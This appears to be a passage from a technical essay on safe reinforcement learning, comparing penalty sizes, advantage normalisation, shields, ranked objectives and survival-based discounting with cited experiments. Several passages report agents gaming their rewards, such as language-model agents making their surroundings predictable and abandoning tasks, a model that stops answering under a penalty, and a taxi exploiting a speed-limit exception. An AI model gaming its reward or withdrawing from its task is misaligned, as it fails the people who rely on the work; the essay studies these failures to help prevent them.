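Suppose only one flight in a group of eight takes the drone's shortcut between the towers. Its advantage is 2.65 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −2.65 in the one where it crashes. On average, training therefore makes the shortcut more likely however large the penalty, even though P* is only 1,000. Training would discourage the shortcut only if it caused a crash more than half the time.

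### Correcting the rescaling

The simplest correction is to subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. The penalised answer then has an advantage of −P(n − 1)/n, which again depends on the size of the penalty.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a small bonus instead of a penalty. Language-model agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator and earned a bonus for predicting what they would observe next. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, so a tenfold increase in the coefficient had no consistent effect on their size. All three agents learned to make their surroundings predictable and almost stopped completing tasks, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents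 trained without the bonus.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards does the most harm when those rewards are nearly equal. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for language-model reasoning, found that the standard deviation is then tiny, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. When rewards varied more, training worked about equally well with or without the division. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where rewards measure degrees of quality, removing the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

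However, this correction brings back the noise from large, rare penalties. As a compromise, *ViRA* divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which limits the size of the update but keeps the ratios between advantages from different groups.

Another approach is to normalise task rewards and safety costs separately and combine them with a chosen weight. Li and Shi do this for their penalties, and *SafeDojo* (2026) does it for robots. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with normalising the combined reward, using a learned weight (a Lagrange multiplier) for each cost.

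In one experiment, a vision-language model with three billion parameters was trained to drive in simulation. Separate normalisation raised the share of ordinary scenarios in which the car stayed within the permitted driving area from 88.7% to 92.8%, though the car made less progress along its route. In harder scenarios, the share without an at-fault collision rose from 81.0% to 85.3%. A method that used a learned value function instead of groups did better on collisions, avoiding them in 98.6% of ordinary scenarios and 89.5% of harder ones. Comparing answers within a group takes less computation, because it requires no value function.

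Separate normalisation also doesn't make P* the right weight. If one flight in a group takes the shortcut between the towers, its reward advantage is 2.65, and a crash adds a cost advantage of −2.65 times the weight. The weight must therefore exceed 1,000 to deter the shortcut, and P* happens to be 1,000 as well. If the shortcut gained only 0.1 instead of 1, P* would fall to 100, but the weight would still have to exceed 1,000, because normalisation removes the size of the gain.

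### Experiments that changed the penalty

In 2018, Dalal and colleagues made an early comparison of penalties with another safety method. The agent steered a ball or a spaceship towards a target, and touching a boundary ended the episode. The agent received a penalty whenever it came within a set distance of a boundary. This penalty was on the same scale as the task reward. It was 1 in the ball tasks, where the agent could earn at most 1 per step, and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks, where it earned 1,000 for reaching the target.

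Dalal and colleagues tried six distances on each of four tasks, with ten runs for each. Many episodes ended in violations at every distance, and no distance was consistently best. They then replaced the penalty with a safety layer, which changes each action only as much as a learned model predicts is needed to keep the agent within its limits. With the layer, they counted no violations in any of the ten runs on any task. The count leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that they used to train the model, some of which could end in violations.

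The experiments varied where the penalty applied but not its size, so they don't rule out that a larger penalty would have worked. However, the spaceship results suggest a learning problem. Returns were lower with the penalty than without it, and only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Without the layer, crashes ended so many episodes that the agent rarely found the reward.

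SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles from 2019, penalises side effects such as disturbing patterns that are not part of the task. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports an early sweep over penalty sizes. When the task was to remove patterns, small penalties made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to almost zero only after the agent had stopped doing the task. When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent had a lower combined score than one that did nothing.

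In a third task, the agent had to reach an exit. The sweep also varied the discount factor, which had little effect on the score. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to walk through the sturdy patterns instead of the fragile ones. An agent that did so would have avoided much of the penalty and still reached the exit, so the problem was probably with learning rather than the size of the penalty.

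A larger penalty can coincide with more violations. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path that went slightly beyond its permitted area. With penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each step in violation, the drone broke a constraint on 82.8%, 78.0%, 67.0% and 74.5% of training steps. Training did not converge with penalties above 1. For optimal policies, ρ never rises with the penalty, so the increase from 67.0% to 74.5% must come from the learning process or from chance. Results varied enough between the five runs at each setting that chance could explain the increase.

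Hao (2026) ran the most informative recent sweep, in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal by going around two pillars, whose size and exact position it could not observe. The arm received a penalty for each step inside a pillar, but the episode continued. Hao trained the arm with pillars of radius 30 mm and then tested it with wider ones. The last row of the table shows results with a second penalty added, which starts 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer.

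| Collision penalty per step | Runs | Closest distance to a pillar in training conditions | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus the penalty for closeness | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With the original pillars, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut the share of attempts with a collision from 6.5% to 1.0%. With the widest pillars, only two of the ten runs at a penalty of 10 reached the goal without a collision in at least half of their attempts, while all 30 runs that also penalised closeness did. Hao also tried a penalty of 1 in two preliminary runs, which left a distance of only 5.5 mm.

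A robot arm that passes 10 mm from a 30 mm pillar incurs no collision penalty, however large the penalty is set. The arm never collides with wider pillars in training, so it doesn't learn to leave room for them. Hao notes that a penalty above 10 might still work but could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

Penalising closeness also gives the agent a signal before any collision occurs. In half of the runs with this penalty, collisions had stopped for good by the first check, at 15,000 training steps, compared with a median of 127,500 steps without it. But the penalty also applies to positions from which the arm could safely continue. The arm's paths were about 19% longer with the penalty than without it, and at the end of training the arm reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts instead of 99.0%.

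### Making rare failures common in a simulator

If a designer has a simulator, they can use importance sampling to train on failures that would otherwise be seldom seen. The simulator makes the failures more common, and the algorithm corrects for this by giving each simulated failure a smaller weight.

In the earlier shortcut with 20 gusts, the drone crashes only if every gust blows the wrong way, each with probability 1/2. If the simulator raises that probability to 0.9, the drone crashes on 12% of flights instead of about one in a million. The algorithm then weights each crash by (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 0.0000078. Since 0.12 × 0.0000078 is about one in a million, the estimated crash rate is correct on average. A thousand flights simulated at 0.9 give a typical error of about 9%. The same accuracy would take about 145 million flights at the original probability.

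The altered simulated flights are much less useful for estimating task return. Each gust that blows the right way multiplies a flight's weight by five, so a few unusual flights can dominate the average. It is better to estimate task return from ordinary flights and use the altered ones only for crashes. The correction also requires accurate gust probabilities, because small errors in them multiply, as they do when calculating P*.

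### Separate estimates of reward and risk

Many algorithms already learn separate estimates of task reward and safety cost. *CSPO*, for example, uses a different neural network for each. If the safety network predicts the probability of a violation, its outputs only need to range from 0 to 1, and the algorithm can multiply them by P afterwards. A crash then doesn't distort the estimates of task return.

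However, multiplying the predicted crash probability by P also multiplies any error in it. At a penalty of 2,000, an error of 0.001 in that probability changes the value of a route by 2, which is twice what the drone gains by flying between the towers. *CSPO* acknowledges a similar limitation, because its correction depends on accurate estimates of how the cost changes with the policy, and these estimates become noisy when costs are rare.

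Using a separate network to learn penalties does not remove the need to choose their scale. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses such a network to penalize actions that a safeguard had to correct. Training was stable at every penalty factor tested on two of four tasks, but a quadrotor needed a high factor and a navigation task worked best with a low one.

Che and colleagues leave the penalty out of training altogether. Their model answers every question and estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate probabilities. The designer applies the penalty only after training, by withholding answers whose probability is too low. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

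With the penalty in the training reward instead, the model soon stopped answering. On 500 questions it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to less than 1% within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still correct at least 94% of the time. This experiment did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so rescaling cannot explain the result.

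### Raising the penalty gradually

A low penalty at the start gives the agent time to learn the task before mistakes are heavily penalized. Che and colleagues' theory suggests this would help. Their model stops answering only if answering every question would lose points on average. If 55% of its answers are correct, answering everything loses points when the penalty exceeds 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. In their simulations, a penalty of 1 caused no collapse, but with a penalty of 4.5 the model stopped answering entirely. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues failed to train the drone with penalties above 1, which also suggests starting low.

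Neither experiment raised the penalty during training, so they are better evidence for starting with a low penalty than for raising it later. A model that still cannot tell good answers from bad ones when the penalty passes 1.2 could still stop answering at that point. The designer must also continue training long enough after the penalty passes P*, and with enough exploration, for the agent to find a safer policy.

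Li and Shi do the reverse late in training, reducing the penalty once the agent reliably follows the rules. Their method, which includes this step, brought violations close to zero in their tests. But if training continues after the penalty has fallen below P*, breaking the rules once again yields more reward than following them, and an agent that still explores may relearn to break them.

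## Safety filters and ranked objectives: methods that need no penalty size

A designer can avoid choosing a penalty size by blocking unsafe actions, by ranking safety above reward, or by making a violation shrink the agent's future reward. Each method has its own requirement, such as a model of the environment, a tolerance for error, or enough reward still to come.

### Working backwards from a crash

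A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces the action if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how to find the unsafe actions for the delivery drone. The designer ignores how likely each gust is and assumes that any possible gust could happen at any time. The calculation starts with a list of the cells that contain buildings. It then adds every cell in which, whatever the drone does, some gust could push it into a cell already on the list, and it repeats this step until no more cells can be added.

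In the article's example, cells 5A and 5B contain buildings, the wind blows from the southwest, and the drone in cell 4A can fly north or east. Flying east takes it into the building in 5A, and flying north takes it to 4B or, if there is a gust, into the building in 5B. Both actions can end in a crash, so 4A is dangerous. If 4B is also dangerous, 3A is too, because a gust can carry the drone from 3A to 4B whether it flies north or east. The filter blocks every action that could lead to a dangerous cell.

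Computing time grows in proportion to the model's size, and the designer can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. Current methods can handle billions of states. The calculation does not use task rewards, so its result stays valid when they change, whereas P* must be recalculated.

### Training behind a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well an agent can learn its task, though many researchers have assumed that filters do. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes leave the agent in a state from which it can avoid violations forever.

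By the theorem, an agent that trains behind a perfect filter never commits a violation, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges behind the filter. If the learned policy is within a small amount ε of the best return possible behind the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof compares the actions the agent can bring about. Suppose in some state two safe actions are worth 10 and 8 and an unsafe one is worth 11. If the filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 8, the agent's three proposals are worth 10, 8 and 8, and the best is still 10. The same is true in every state, so the best values with the filter equal those of the best safe policy. A penalty above P* makes the same policy optimal, but the filter also prevents violations during learning.

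The result requires a filter that blocks only unsafe actions. If it blocked the safe action worth 10 too, the agent could get only 8. The agent must also start in a safe state, rewards must be bounded, and neither the rewards nor the dynamics may change over time. Finally, at least one state must be safe against every possible disturbance. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, there may be no such state outdoors.

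The filter must stay in place after training. If it replaces the unsafe action with the safe action worth 10, proposing either action has the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. Without the filter, the agent might take the unsafe action.

### A simulated car with two filters

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the wall. They ran each method five times and compared violations over 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

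One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop within a fixed number of steps. No violations occurred with this filter in any run on either task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary SAC, whose episodes ended at a violation. The car's final return was at least as high with either filter as with the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the car also learned faster and earned a higher return with the simulating filter than with SAC, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

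These runs don't include the work of building the filters. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the fallback policy took two million steps to train, 20 times as many as the car had for the goal task. The violation counts leave out that training, which probably included many crashes. The simulating filter also needs an accurate simulator to look 100 steps ahead at every step, even after training. For the other filter, the researchers tried several safety cut-offs and kept those with the best results, 0.4 on one task and 0.1 on the other, so they still had a number to tune. They did not test SAC with an explicit penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a large one would have done as well.

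Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The filter that uses simulation also blocks safe actions if the fallback policy fails to stop the car in time. Yun and colleagues, whose filter kept the simulated vehicle in its lane, state this limitation in their own theorem, under which the result is optimal only among policies that their backup manoeuvre can certify as safe. Their guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics, and they tested the filter on systems with up to ten state variables.

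### Small risks that add up

Where perfect safety is impossible, a filter has to allow some risk, and rare events become a problem again. If the agent keeps taking even a tiny risk forever, harm becomes nearly certain. Over an unlimited horizon, a filter that accounts for probabilities therefore blocks nearly as much as one that ignores them.

The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a tolerance ε by behaving as safely as possible afterwards. In a test with a 5% chance of a gust in each cell and a horizon of 20 steps, drones with a tolerance of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with no shield. They also did better than a drone with a tolerance of zero, which flew all the way around a building. The designer must choose h and ε instead of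 a penalty.

A shield that judges each action without counting past risk can let the total risk exceed the intended limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 10%, and the agent can choose action A or B at each step. Suppose A is harmless and B causes a violation 10% of the time. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on, and it allows B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that chooses B all four times has a 34% chance of a violation. The paper accepts this weakness because a shield that ignores past risk is easier to compute.

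Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, restore the guarantee by giving each step its own limit and requiring the limits to sum to no more than the total. In the example, an even split allows 2.5% per step, which blocks B altogether, even though choosing B once would be acceptable. For an unlimited horizon, the limits must shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. For a total of 10%, one series they suggest gives a limit of 6.1% at the first step and 0.06% at the tenth.

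The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is less wasteful because it tracks the remaining risk. The agent starts with an allowance of 10%. If it chooses A, it keeps the whole allowance. If it chooses B and survives, its allowance is zero, so it must choose A from then on. Every policy behind this shield stays within the total risk limit, and the best of them is almost as good as the best policy within that limit. But the agent must also decide how to divide its allowance among the possible next states, which makes learning harder. On four small tasks with known dynamics, Goodall and Belardinelli got higher returns with their simpler method. On one of them, the average return was 26.3 instead of 19.0, and the share of safe episodes was also slightly higher.

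Since no shield can enforce a limit above zero without blocking some acceptable policies, Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. An optimistic shield lets the agent act freely until it has taken too much risk, while a pessimistic one overrides the agent until it has been safe enough.

A shield can also learn the probabilities from experience, but estimating small risks takes a lot of data. In one version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method, the number of times the agent must try each action in each state grows with (H/ε)², where H is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent and ε is the permitted error. With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, that factor alone is a million. This applies to dangerous actions too, so the agent may have to try them many times before the shield can reliably block them. *ProSh* (2025) also tracks a risk allowance without a known model, but its rules for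 updating the allowance hold only approximately.

### Violations first, then reward

Alcaraz avoids penalties by ranking the objectives. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future violations and one of future reward. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and, among those, chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

In an example from the thesis, a self-driving taxi is about to pick up a customer on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Stopping on the road is forbidden because a parking space is nearby.

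| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. A penalty above 40 would lead to the same choice, but if stopping were worth a million, the penalty would have to exceed 999,940. The ranking would need no change, because no reward can make up for even the smallest increase in expected violations. It therefore acts like an infinite penalty, except that it can still compare actions that all carry some risk, as in route planning with dead ends.

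The ranking works as intended only if equally safe actions have exactly equal estimates, and learned estimates are rarely equal. Suppose an early mistake gives a safe action an estimate of one violation. At the thesis's learning rate of 0.05, the estimate is still about 0.006 after 100 correct updates. The agent rejects that action for one with an estimate of 0, however much reward it loses. If four actions are equally safe and their estimates contain random errors of the same typical size, the agent picks the most rewarding one only a quarter of the time.

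Alcaraz's solution is a tolerance. Suppose that action a has no expected violations and a reward of 10, b has 1 expected violation and a reward of 20, and c has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent keeps a and c, then chooses c for its higher reward. Small differences in expected violations no longer decide the choice, but the agent accepts 0.2 expected violations for any extra reward, even 0.01. The tolerance also applies at every decision, so the extra violations can add up, as they do with the shield.

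The thesis also suggests setting the tolerance to 10% of the gap between the safest and the least safe action. In this example, that gives 0.1, and the agent chooses a. But adding an action with 10 expected violations would raise the tolerance to 1, and the agent would then choose b, which is less safe, even though it would never take the added action.

Ranking safety above reward also does not correct for violations missing from the data. If the agent has never crashed on a risky shortcut, it estimates zero violations there. The shortcut then ties with the safe route on safety, and the agent takes it for the extra reward.

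In tests on a small grid, the taxi learned to avoid all violations and earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79. In a version without a penalty for waiting, it earned the maximum by waiting until evening, when an exception to the speed limit applied. The ranking minimises whatever the designer has labelled a violation, and using the exception did not count as one. When Alcaraz allowed one violation on another map, the taxi cut across a forbidden stretch of pavement to earn more.

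Training for safety first may also leave an agent too cautious when the designer allows some risk. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a simulated vehicle trained this way took conservative routes, possibly because its training started from the safest policy.

### Losing future reward

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward at the step where a violation occurs, and all later rewards, by a number α between 0 and 1, instead of subtracting a penalty. The worse the violation, the smaller α is. At α = 0, the agent gets no reward from that step on, as if it had died.

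Suppose that the agent can earn a total of V from now on by acting safely, or gain an extra b now by committing a violation that otherwise changes nothing. The violation is worth α(V + b), so it fails to pay when

b < V × (1 − α) / α

In the paper's main experiments, a violation of size 1 gives an α of about 0.82, so the right-hand side is 0.22 × V. If an agent has 100 units of reward ahead, a violation that gains 1 lowers its total from 100 to 82.7. If it has only 4 units ahead, the same violation raises its total from 4 to 4.1. The method therefore deters an agent least when it has little reward ahead, for example near the end of a task.

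One advantage is that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. If the designer multiplies them all by ten, V and b both grow tenfold and the agent makes the same choice, whereas P* would rise tenfold.

Rare violations are harder to deter, because the agent can lose at most the reward ahead of it, whereas a penalty can be larger than that. The drone's shortcut between the towers gains 1 and causes a crash once in 1,000 flights. Even with α = 0, the shortcut is worth 0.999 × (V + 1), which is less than V only if V is above 999.

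Negative rewards are also a problem because multiplying them by α brings them closer to zero, which rewards the violation. Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative, and add a constant to every reward if some are. This constant works like the alive bonus that Thomas and colleagues removed from their walking robots. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of about 10 per step would be worth 1,000 units in total to an agent that could continue forever, enough to deter the drone from the shortcut. But the designer then has to choose the size of the bonus instead of the size of a penalty. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the probability of survival.

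The method suits tasks in which the agent always has much to lose. In one test, a simulated human body with 90 muscles was rewarded for walking with little effort, and violations included excessive force on the ground or the joints. Its gait was most realistic after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an established method, and the two scored about the same for realism (62.9% and 64.6%). Results on Safety Gymnasium were mixed. In a task where a car has to press buttons, one version of the method, tested at several fixed strengths, either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. Milosevic and colleagues stress that their method discourages unsafe actions but doesn't prohibit them, and they recommend a shield or similar safeguard where a guarantee is necessary.

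### The case for penalties

A filter has to predict a violation, which usually takes a model or a simulator, whereas a penalty only requires that someone can recognise the violation afterwards. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly. Exact calculations also become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Oh and colleagues put the limit for the standard method at about six continuous state variables, while their car's observations had at least 40.

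Penalties also work with any learning algorithm. Ranking requires a second set of estimates and a different rule for choosing actions, and the survival method changes how the algorithm discounts future rewards. Once training has succeeded, a penalised policy avoids violations without a filter running at every step.

These advantages matter most where a designer can tolerate violations during training, as in a simulator, because a penalty cannot prevent them.

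A designer can combine a filter with a penalty, and the size of the penalty then matters much less. If an agent trains behind a perfect filter and receives a small penalty whenever the filter replaces its action, it could always have proposed the replacement itself, with the same result and no penalty. Any positive penalty therefore makes every unsafe proposal worse than some safe one, however rare or delayed the violation would have been. An optimal policy then never triggers the filter, so it would be safe even if the filter failed. A real learner may still need a larger penalty to learn to avoid the filter, as the quadrotor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* did.
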